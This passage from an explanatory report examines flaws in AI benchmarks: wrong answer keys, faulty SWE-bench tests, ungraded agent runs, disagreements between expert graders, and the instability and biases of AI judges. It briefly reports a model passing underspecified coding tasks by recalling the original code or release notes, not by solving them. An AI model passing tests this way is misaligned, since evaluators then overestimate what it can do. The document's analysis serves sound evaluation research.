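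The corrections raised scores on the text-only questions by about 8 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33% to 43%. The seven models with full results stayed in the same order, except that an exact tie became a near tie. On the questions whose wording or answer Alibaba had revised, however, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained less overall than four of its six competitors, so the revisions don't seem to have favored it.

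One of the corrections is debatable. The question concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The original key gave a figure below 1, because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had watched the system run could defend the old answer. The correction depended on deciding that the question was about the mathematics rather than how the system behaves in practice.

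### Physicists regrade 308 failures

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited six physics benchmarks, including PHYBench and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The team, based mainly at Yale, matched each question to a faculty member or graduate researcher in its subfield. These reviewers attributed 194 of 308 apparent model errors to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model.

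The reviewers also found genuine errors by the model, which shows that they weren't simply siding with it. One question asked for the sum of three numbers, and GPT-5.6 Sol found the right numbers (48, 16 and 128) in all four attempts but added their reciprocals each time.

The headline increases can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79% after the reviewers removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model averaged about 96 correct answers before and about 91 afterward, so the rise came from the smaller total. Dropping a question with a wrong key is fair, but the reviewers had checked only questions that the model failed, so flawed questions that it passed stayed in.

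CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, provides better evidence. The reviewers examined all 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% on nearly the same questions.

CritPt is a benchmark of 70 research-level physics challenges whose official answers are private. The testing company Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% on it. Ansari and colleagues worked out their own answers to 56 of the challenges and scored the model at 83%, before changing the wording of any question. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set. Differences in the harness might explain part of the gap. Apart from that, the physicists and the official grader must disagree about many answers. These disputes probably have provable answers, but nobody can say which side is right without comparing the physicists'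 answers with the private official ones.

### When every model disagrees with the key

Expert audits are expensive, so researchers look for shortcuts. One is to check the questions on which many models agree with each other but not with the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on 5,406 MMLU questions, using four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

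The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the researchers could not resolve the other six. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had caught 34 of the 63. The models were not always right when the key was wrong. One question had no fully correct option, and on another, the experts chose an answer that neither the key nor the models had given.

Unanimity was correct in all 63 resolved cases, but it has been less reliable in other tests. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious GPQA-Diamond questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong key in only one. Another was ambiguous, and the third merely repeated one of its wrong options.

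Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examines MMStar, a test of questions about images. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases, compared with about 26% if their errors were unrelated. On 134 of the 1,500 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which the key marks wrong. These questions should be rechecked, but agreement among three models trained on similar data is weaker evidence of an error in the key than agreement among three independent sources.

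Looking for keys that every model disagrees with also misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the keys in the Colorado comparison, but the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them, so the method would have missed the other 51.

Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a statistical method that flags questions unusually many models get wrong. A language model then explains what might be wrong with each flagged question, and a person decides. The paper reports that 84% of the questions flagged across nine benchmarks were flawed. A maintainer who changed every flagged key without checking would therefore have damaged about one sound question for every five they repaired.

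### Tests that reject working code

Hidden tests can reject correct solutions. One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns Pylint, a tool for checking Python programs. Users had complained that its diagrams ignored type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of data a function expects. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import but the task description never mentions. A model could fix the diagrams correctly, give its function a different name, and fail before the tests checked its work.

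OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not mention, as in the Pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description. One task's description mentioned a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

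These tasks had already passed one inspection. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove this kind of fault.

Faulty tests can also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

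OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led the company to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 tasks broken. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion before they saw the automated analysis, and found 249 broken.

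The two reviews differed on at least 49 tasks, although OpenAI organized both and they covered the same material. The engineers and agents also disagreed about what was wrong. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers were more than twice as likely to name overly lenient tests as a task's main fault. OpenAI's published estimate of 30% lies between the two results, 27% and 34%. OpenAI could not correct the official benchmark, which belongs to Scale AI.

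### Runs that nobody graded

A score can be wrong even when the answer key is right and the tests are sound, because the grader may never have run. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes detailed records of its tests. In one test, an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated airline customer. HAL ran nine models in two harnesses, one written for this benchmark and one for general use. Scores were 13 percentage points lower with the general harness on tasks that involved the airline's database.

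The benchmark grades a conversation only after it formally ends, for instance when the simulated customer signs off. The general harness often sent a last message and stopped without formally ending the conversation. The grader therefore ran on only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the other harness, and HAL recorded the ungraded ones as failures. Liu applied the benchmark's own grading rule to the saved conversations without rerunning any model. The general harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the two harnesses disappeared.

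The increase is open to objection because most of it came from tasks in which the right outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass. Liu replies that the specialized harness had benefited from the same rule all along. On tasks that did require a change, the general harness's score still rose from 28% to 33%. The agent had made the required change in every newly passed conversation on those tasks, so HAL had recorded successes as failures. Regrading can't settle whether doing nothing should ever count as a success, because that is a dispute about the rules.

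Regrading can introduce new errors. On a related benchmark, τ²-bench, a newer version of the grading software misread four old files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. A correct, announced fix also changed the rankings, moving Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

HAL's records had another fault that could easily have led someone reviewing a disputed grade to credit an agent with work it never did. The grader replayed the correct actions to decide whether an agent had succeeded, and the software saved them in the list of the agent's own actions. Liu found these replayed actions in 68% of 2,334 records.

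HAL's maintainers reproduced the errors and posted warnings within five weeks of Liu's report, but they did not change the published numbers. Liu also had to correct the audit, because its first version missed 73 conversations that HAL had graded.

### How far wrong keys lower a score

Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's keys is wrong, and that a model gives the right answer to a share *a* of the questions. If the wrong keys are spread evenly, a share *e* of the model's right answers will fail. A wrong answer could also pass by matching a wrong key, but that is very unlikely when the answers are long numbers or complicated expressions. The model's score is then approximately

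$$\text{score} \approx a(1-e)$$

Even a perfect model, with *a* = 1, can't be expected to score more than 1 − *e*. The table shows what three models would score at some of the error rates reported above.

| Share of wrong keys | Right on 100% | Right on 90% | Right on 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 67% |
| 18% | 82% | 74% | 57% |
| 29% | 71% | 64% | 50% |
| 42% | 58% | 52% | 41% |

A wrong answer is more likely to match a wrong key on a multiple-choice test. With four options and random mistakes, these matches add (1 − *a*)*e*/3 to the score, where *a* is the share of questions the model gets right and *e* is the share of keys that are wrong. For a model that is right on 70% of questions when 18% of the keys are wrong, that is about two percentage points.

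Wrong keys can make a model look safer than it is. In the invented hacking test, a score of 70% was strong evidence of a dangerous ability. If 10% of the keys were wrong, a model would have to succeed on about 78% of the tasks to score 70%. If more than 30% were wrong, even a perfect model would probably score below 70%.

The formula may also explain some apparent plateaus. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, which would put the ceiling near 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. FrontierMath is a more striking case, because in October 2025 Epoch AI pooled all its runs and found that models had solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once, and a later review found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, leaving about 57% without known faults. The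 close match must be partly luck, since models can sometimes get the expected answer to a flawed problem and had surely failed some sound ones. Before the review, Epoch AI had concluded that about 20% of the problems were likely out of reach for the models of the time, but many of the problems that seemed too hard probably contained errors.

The formula fails for SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, no model should score much above 70%, yet the best has reached 80.3%. This is partly because some broken tasks are too easy. But counting only the other tasks that the engineers judged broken still gives a ceiling of about 75%. Models must therefore have passed some tasks whose tests required things the description didn't mention, either by guessing well or by remembering the original code.

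Evenly spread errors shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. If 20% of keys are wrong, models that are right on 95% and 85% of questions score 76% and 68%. Similarly, corrections to FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam raised scores a lot but hardly changed the overall rankings. The order changes when a fault affects some models more than others, as HAL's did. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after Stanford's researchers corrected a benchmark. A buyer choosing between two models may therefore tolerate random errors in the key, but a company comparing one model with a fixed danger threshold can't, because the errors change the model's score.

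### What the audits could not settle

| Benchmark | What reviewers examined | What was left |
|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark and CritPt | 106 questions | 3 that they could not repair (3%) |
| FrontierMath | 147 flawed problems | 12 that Epoch AI removed (8%) |
| MMLU | 69 unanimous disagreements with the key | 6 unresolved (9%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 flagged tasks | At least 49 on which two reviews differed (17%) |
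| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | 689 uncertain (28%) |

The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be averaged. They do suggest that competent people can find the right answer in most disputes over answer keys in mathematics and the exact sciences, given the materials and enough time. For those disputes, a right to see the key and a duty to correct it would help more than a new authority.

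Some of the remaining questions were uncertain only because the right expert wasn't available. Zhai and colleagues did not try to repair questions in the humanities and some other fields, where they thought correctness was hard to establish. Of the answers that failed their first check, they left about two-thirds uncertain in physics, compared with about 4% in mathematics. But the physicists in the Yale-led audit repaired or confirmed nearly every question they took on in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, so a shortage of physicists may explain much of the uncertainty about physics.

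Ambiguous questions are harder, because fixing the question doesn't settle the grades already given. A CritPt question asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. The reviewers specified the convention, leaving one right answer, but a model that had used the other convention was not wrong when it answered. Someone has to decide, on grounds other than physics, whether to accept both answers, discard the question or run the model again.

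Formal proof reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an evaluation made up of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, written in the proof-checking language Lean. A program can verify every step of a model's proof, so the proof's validity is not open to dispute. People can still dispute whether the Lean version matches the question Erdős asked.

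Most of the disagreements over code were of this kind. OpenAI's reviewers counted a task as underspecified if its tests enforced a requirement that a programmer could not reasonably have inferred. Anyone can run the tests to see what they require, but experienced engineers can disagree about what a programmer should have inferred from the surrounding code, because that is a matter of professional judgment.

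## When experts grade the same work differently

When competent experts grade the same work differently, sometimes one of them has missed something. But experts can also disagree after reading the answer correctly and applying the rubric properly, and then there may be no single right grade.

### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose a model is asked why a PCR, a routine technique for copying a stretch of DNA, produced nothing and how to fix it. Under the rubric, advice passes if it is "good enough to give a trained technician". The model recommends lowering the temperature of one step from 60 to 55 °C and doubling the starting DNA. Graders A and B pass the answer, but grader C fails it for one of four kinds of reason.

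| Cause | Why C fails the answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | C misread 55 °C as 65 °C. | Point out the mistake and let C regrade. |
| An unclear rubric | The answer never mentions a control sample. The rubric doesn't say whether an answer must spell out routine steps. | Clarify the rubric and regrade every answer it affects. |
| Missing information | The right temperature depends on the primers (short pieces of DNA that start the copying), and nobody told the graders which ones the laboratory used. | Find out. If the model wasn't told either, correct the question and run it again. |
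| A difference of professional judgment | The answer changes two things at once. C calls this bad practice, because nobody will learn which change worked. A and B call it a sensible way to save time. | Record both views. If the test needs one grade, somebody has to choose. |

A majority vote passes the answer in all four cases. Voting works well against careless mistakes. If each grader independently makes one on 10% of answers, the majority of a panel of three will be wrong on only 2.8%. Voting is less reliable when information is missing, since A and B may have made the same wrong assumption about the primers.

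When a dispute is about professional judgment, a vote hides the disagreement. Suppose a third of all qualified biologists would fail the answer for C's reason. A random panel of three would then pass it 74% of the time, so the grade would depend on who was invited. A panel of 101 would almost certainly pass it, and that verdict would look much more secure, even though a third of biologists would still disagree with it.

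It is hard to tell from the grades alone which of the four causes explains a disagreement. The chemistry experts who rated Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 differed by about three levels on a scale from 0 to 4. One of them may have overlooked something, or they may have tried different tasks, understood "meaningful time" differently, or disagreed about what is difficult in a weapons program. Each cause would need a different response, which is a good reason for STREAM to ask companies how they settled such differences.

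Two graders who agree about every line of a proof could still give it opposite grades if they use different rubrics. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two policies for grading mathematical proofs. Suppose a proof states an intermediate result it needs and sketches a plausible route to it, but leaves out the difficult argument. The omission is a substantial fault under the first policy, which uses the standard of a rigorous olympiad solution, but a minor one under the second, which accepts expert-level sketches.

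### Proofs that passed and then failed

A proof in research mathematics should have one right grade, since it either establishes its result or doesn't. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. For the first batch, in February 2026, developers assessed their own systems' proofs with advice from experts, and the organizers didn't grade them.

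OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the company's ten solutions had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six, according to Scientific American. OpenAI had published its proofs on February 14. Six days later, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had first thought its solution to problem 2 was likely correct but, after the official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, now believed it was wrong.

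Google DeepMind entered two versions of Aletheia, its mathematics agent. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how several grades changed. The team had marked one solution to problem 10 incorrect because an expert and the lead author miscommunicated. The experts reassessed it and all agreed that it was correct. A solution to problem 7 arrived late, and the team had little expertise in the subject, so it guessed that the proof was wrong. A closer reading showed that the proof was correct.

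Problem 7 also shows that a grader can lack information specialists take for granted. Specialists assume that the semisimple Lie groups in the problem are "linear", though not all such groups are. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) warns that an AI grader unaware of this convention could easily report a flaw that isn't there. A mathematician from another field might make the same mistake. One precaution is to let graders decline to grade, as *RMA* (2026) did when it recruited at least three mathematicians to independently grade solutions to each First Proof problem.

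Problem 8 was the hardest to grade. Before the deadline, three out of three experts had passed each version's solution. Experts who later read the first version's proof more closely found important steps sketchy, and the team downgraded it to "inadequate". A mathematician inside the company had concerns about the second version's proof, so the team asked for more opinions and got seven in total. Five experts passed it and two considered it incomplete. The specialists in the field split three to one and the mathematicians from neighboring fields two to one, so a lack of specialist knowledge doesn't explain the disagreement.

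Feng and colleagues concluded that all seven experts essentially agreed about the mathematics in the proof for problem 8. The experts differed over whether it was "publishable after minor revisions", the team's definition of correct. The team disclosed the split and counted the problem as a success by majority vote. That gave Aletheia its headline result of six problems solved out of ten, though a stricter reader could reasonably count five.

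### Refereeing at First Proof

For the second batch, the organizers ran and graded the test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure modeled on journal refereeing. The organizers recruited 30 expert referees, three for each problem, and gave each of the 39 solutions to two or three of them. Randomly assigned animal names hid which system wrote each solution. Referees could ask each other for mathematical clarification but had to reach their own judgments. For each solution, every assigned referee recommended one of four grades, and an editorial board read the reports and issued a single verdict with its reasons.

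The board rated 5 solutions essentially flawless and 12 as needing minor revisions, and these 17 counted as passes. Three needed major revisions, and the board rejected the other 19.

When some referees asked where the boundaries between the grades lay, the editors gave them a test for any solution with a mathematical error or gap. If the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it, without checking the correction themselves, the revision was minor. This test is much clearer than "publishable after minor revisions", and might have prevented some of the argument over Aletheia's proof. It still requires professional judgment, because two referees can have different amounts of confidence in the same repair.

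Abouzaid and colleagues describe referees disagreeing over the grades for two solutions. They don't give an overall rate of agreement, and their summaries may leave out smaller differences. For one solution, a referee recommended minor revisions while another considered the proof essentially flawless. For the other, the referees debated between major revisions and rejection. Neither disagreement affected whether the solution passed, so the pass count was more reliable than the four-level grades.

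More checking could not easily have ended the second split. The proof relied on a claim that the AI system wrongly said was already in the literature. The referees spent a lot of time on the claim, thought it was probably true, and agreed that proving it would take substantial work. They all knew what was missing, but they had to decide whether a proof with a gap of that size is a poor draft or a failure. The editors chose failure.

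Before the grading was complete, the editors also told referees that a comprehensible, mathematically correct solution should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. One solution to problem 2 followed a published paper by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, in some parts line by line, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this, but the solution passed under their rule. The rule is defensible in a test of mathematical ability, but a test of whether AI can write publishable papers would need a different one.

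In First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (*Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). They no longer had to decide how much a missing citation should lower a correct proof's grade. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved seven of the ten problems but gave adequate citations in only four solutions (First Proof, 2026).

Separate scores can still hide disagreement within each category. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. First Proof's chart shows average scores, so a 1 from one referee and a 0 from another look the same as two scores of 0.5. Readers can check for disagreement in the referee reports, which First Proof publishes.

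Other projects ask another expert to break ties. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, 48 expert evaluators spent more than 1,000 hours grading. Two of them graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. If the third expert sides with one of the first two, this is a majority vote and has the same weakness.

### How the myeloma study settled disagreements

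*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) used a more informative method. The study tested how well AI systems answer questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors may treat for decades. The systems ran on an open-weight model that was well behind the frontier, but doctors used the method to write the answer key before they saw any AI output, so it doesn't depend on the model.

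The researchers asked five questions about each of 100 patients. The easiest needed a single document, such as whether the patient was currently taking a particular drug. The hardest required combining many records, such as whether the patient qualified for a certain cell therapy. A senior hematologist trained four oncologists, and two of them answered each question independently. They ignored documents from after a cutoff date and, when records conflicted, followed the most recent one. They could abstain if the records didn't clearly support an answer.

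The two oncologists agreed on 326 of the 500 questions, or 65%. The researchers dropped 29 questions on which both abstained. The other 145 went to the senior hematologist, who saw the two answers side by side, along with any comments and the documents each oncologist had selected as evidence. The hematologist could also open the same patient records, and could accept either answer or write a different one. If only one oncologist had answered, the hematologist checked that answer before accepting it. The hematologist ruled on 143 questions and abstained on two, so the final answer key had 469 answers.

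The hematologist also classified the disagreements.

| What the hematologist found | Questions |
|---|---|
| Equivalent answers in different words | 56 |
| An error or omission that would not change a clinical decision | 52 |
| Different conclusions that would change the patient's care | 12 |
| An ambiguous question or record | 10 |
| Only one oncologist had answered (not classified further) | 8 |
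| Two correct answers at different levels of detail | 5 |

The agreement rate was 65%, but only 12 of the disagreements, on 2.6% of the questions in the final key, would have affected a patient's care. Another 61 weren't disagreements about medicine. Agreement fell as the questions got harder. Where both oncologists answered, they agreed on 83% of the easiest questions (kappa 0.69) and 61% of the hardest (kappa 0.57).

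Classifying disagreements by importance also showed a difference in safety between the AI and the oncologists that simple error rates would have missed. The best system made errors on 12.2% of questions, while the oncologists' disagreements involved an error or a different clinical conclusion on 13.6%. But 58% of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of the oncologists' disagreements. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the researchers counted the oncologists' disagreements before adjudication but compared the system with the finished key.

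The method has two weaknesses. Its categories mostly record how much a disagreement mattered, and only partly why it arose. In the 12 serious cases, some oncologists may have misread a document, while others may have disagreed about treatment. The method also depends heavily on one hematologist, who drafted the questions, trained the oncologists, ruled on their disagreements, and later classified the AI system's errors. Another oncologist independently reclassified 46 of those errors, with a kappa of 0.67, but nobody similarly checked the rulings on the oncologists' disagreements.

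The finished key still contained errors. In one run, the system lost some or all of the credit on 115 questions. The hematologist reviewed these and found that the key was wrong on 11 and that both the key and the system's answer were defensible on another 39. Among the hardest questions, both answers were defensible in 18 of the 36 cases. The system's answers fully matched the key on 354 of 469 questions, or 75%. Giving full credit on the 50 questions where the key was wrong or both answers were defensible would raise that to 86%. The higher figure is probably a little generous, because the hematologist reviewed only the answers that had lost credit, and some of the 354 may have matched a mistake in the key.

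### Keeping the history with the label

An answer key that records only the final answer doesn't show whether two experts agreed immediately or a third had to choose between them. One proposal is to store a disputed label's history with the label. For the PCR answer, the record might show that two graders passed it and one failed it, that C objected to changing two things at once, that everyone agreed about the facts, and that a named adjudicator passed it under version 2 of the rubric. If a model's score later came within a point of a danger threshold, a reviewer could find every grade that had depended on a choice between experts' judgments.

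Parts of this already exist. Feng and colleagues kept the grades they had recorded before the First Proof deadline, marked them as out of date and explained each change, so readers can see that three experts once passed a proof that the team now considers inadequate. OpenAI keeps a public history of the hundreds of mathematical results it released in October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that within days this history showed three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones.

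A list of changes to a test is more useful if it records what kind of change each one was. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, argues this about tests of whether models can distinguish a real instruction from one that merely appears in a document. Editing the text around a prompt can change which response is correct, while redrawing the categories of failure may change only how evaluators classify a mistake. Both make old results unreliable, but they need different repairs. Reynolds also treats disagreement as a sign that the question or procedure may be faulty, and allows a question to stay unresolved. The test has only 18 items, which Reynolds labeled alone, so it shows that evaluators can keep such records but not that the records improve grades.

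Detailed histories could make graders less candid if their colleagues can identify them. First Proof publishes its referee reports without names, but one referee complained that an AI solution cited other papers and not "mine". This identified the referee as Schwartz, who had also written the problem. Evaluators can remove such remarks before publication, but in a small field the argument itself may still identify the referee.

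### Finding an error or making a choice

When graders disagree because one of them made a mistake that they could, in principle, be shown, an adjudicator can resolve the disagreement by finding the mistake. First Proof's referees did this when they constructed a counterexample to a step in one proof, and when they found that a theorem in another didn't appear in the paper cited for it. This work requires expertise but, as with a wrong answer key, no special authority. Abouzaid and colleagues describe one error, in which a proof applied a result everywhere although it holds only almost everywhere, as subtle for a non-expert to isolate.

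Software can do some of a referee's work. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) divides refereeing into five functions and finds that a proof checker performs only the checking of correctness and part of one other function. People still have to judge, for example, whether the exposition is adequate.

Graders can usually find missing information too, but if they get it late, they may have to grade a new answer to a corrected question. Unclear rubrics are harder to resolve. For example, graders may disagree about whether an answer must mention a control sample to be "good enough to give a trained technician." If the rubric's writer remembers what they intended, asking them will settle it. If the writer never thought about it, someone has to choose a reading, and that choice can change the grades of many other answers.

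When graders differ in professional judgment, an authority can only choose between their grades. A more senior biologist could settle the grade for the PCR answer, but that wouldn't show that C had made a mistake, and another senior biologist might decide differently. The evaluator can at least make such choices before it knows which systems they will favor, and apply them to every system. First Proof tried to do this by hiding the systems' names from its referees and giving them one rule about citations.

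## Whether an AI judge can settle a dispute

An AI judge can quickly choose between experts' conflicting grades, often for a few cents, and can use the same prompt for every system tested. But its ruling does little to settle the dispute if the same judge would rule differently on a second run or if a different judge would disagree. Researchers have measured how often each happens.

### From rubric to verdict

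The evaluator's software gives the AI judge a prompt built from a template, containing the task, the answer, the rubric, sometimes a reference solution, and the required form of the verdict. The judge usually writes some reasoning first, and a program then extracts the verdict and converts it into a grade. The extraction can fail. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) reports that the program could not read about 24% of the verdicts Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as free text. Ayyagari then used a setting that forces the model to pick from a fixed list.

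The choices on that list affect the grade. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested AI judges on 1,000 attempted solutions to olympiad problems. Each judge saw the problem, a correct proof and the attempt, and gave a score of 0 (incorrect), 1 (partial), 6 (almost) or 7 (correct). A 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The human graders used the whole scale from 0 to 7, so a person could give a 4 where the judge had to choose between a clear fail and a pass.

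### Running the same judge twice

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so two runs can reach different verdicts. Evaluators try to prevent this by fixing the model's version and setting its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Ayyagari did both and ran four judges ten times each on the same material, but some verdicts still changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, and the rates for individual judges ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. One possible cause is that cloud servers process many requests together, which can alter how they round numbers.

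Gemini's overall ranking of the models was steadier than its individual verdicts, and the same models ranked highest in all ten runs. But a dispute over an item is about an individual verdict, and the changes were concentrated on close calls. On the items where its verdict varied at all, Gemini changed it about 40% of the time.

Newer models also grade inconsistently. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, had two AI judges each grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade all four times, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Opus was slightly more consistent on individual rubric items, but its changes more often fell on the items that decided whether a submission passed. GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on one of the stricter pass decisions, but only because it failed every submission.

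Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland ran a similar test on peer review. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, they had AI models each review 200 papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed every paper ten times under identical conditions, for a total of nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the share was in the low thirties percent.

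Requiring ten identical scores in a row is a strict test. If GPT-6 Sol were equally unsteady on every paper, departing from its usual score in only about 5.5% of runs would produce that result. Scores for at least 91.5% of papers stayed within one point, though a one-point change still matters for a paper near the acceptance line.

An evaluator can reduce this variation by running the judge many times and taking a majority vote. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needed an average of 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 runs. But voting doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

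### Order, wording and family

Many judges compare two answers, and some favor an answer because of its position. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) separates this effect from random variation in four small open models. Repeating comparisons in the same order changed none of each model's 100 verdicts, but swapping the two answers changed between 19 and 47 of them. Large recent models are much less sensitive to order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that on JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, swapping the answers changed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 2.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 2.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

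AI judges can also react to how an answer is presented. In tests reported in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the odds of a changed verdict were about 19 times as high after a change of emotional tone as after an added distraction. They were almost five times as high after a claim that most people preferred one answer, and about three times as high after an appeal to authority. These ratios are rough because some of the tests used different questions. Still, someone who disputes a grade can choose their tone and cite authorities, so a judge that responds to such things would reward skilled advocacy.

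The evidence that judges favor their own family of models is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) looked at 12 pairings in which one Qwen model judged another and found signs of favoritism in nine. If each pairing were a coin toss, nine or more would show such signs about 7% of the time. *Play Favorites* (2025), which tested older models, found that GPT and Claude judges scored their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

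A judge may also score its own family's answers higher because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that used tasks with verifiable answers to separate favoritism from quality. Grayzel instead compared a DeepSeek judge with human experts. The judge's pass rate was lower than the experts' by 2.8 percentage points on proofs from another DeepSeek model, 4.8 on proofs from Gemini and 6.9 on proofs from OpenAI's o3. Favoritism would produce this pattern, but the differences are too small to be sure.

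### Replacing the judge

Developers retire old models, so an evaluator may have to regrade with a newer judge. A different judge can give very different grades. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer rated 99% of the 150 papers "weak accept" or higher, while another rated only 7% that high. A new judge can also change which of two models wins. Ayyagari took 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. For 12 pairs, the expected winner came out ahead in every rerun of the main judge, but for only eight did it come out ahead under every judge that evaluated the pair.

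A pass mark set for one judge may therefore be meaningless for another. Rankings may be more informative than ratings. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI peer review, ratings from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were no better than chance at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. The models' percentile rankings placed the accepted paper above the rejected one in about 66% of pairs for Sol and 72% for Astra.

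Human reviewers often disagree with each other, so they are a weak standard for comparison. A single ICLR reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. On a sample of 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with that average, compared with 0.23 for a single human, though the difference could be due to chance.

### 121 disputed proofs

Grayzel's main panel consisted of three inexpensive open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Under the strictest rule, which required all three to pass a proof, the panel disagreed with the human grader on 121 of the 1,000 proofs. It passed 45 that the human had failed and failed 76 that the human had passed. Kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was about 0.73.

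A majority vote agreed with the human about as often as the unanimous rule did but made different mistakes. It passed 91% of the proofs that the human had passed, compared with 78% under the unanimous rule. However, about 26% of the proofs it passed were ones the human had failed, compared with about 15%. Someone has to decide whether it is worse to fail a good proof or to pass a bad one. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, requiring unanimity for a pass would tend to make a model look safer than it is.

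To find out who was right, Grayzel had GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges, regrade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the judges on 18 and with the human on 22. Proofs that only the panel had passed were overrepresented in the sample, and adjusting for that brings the judges' share to about 48%, an almost even split.

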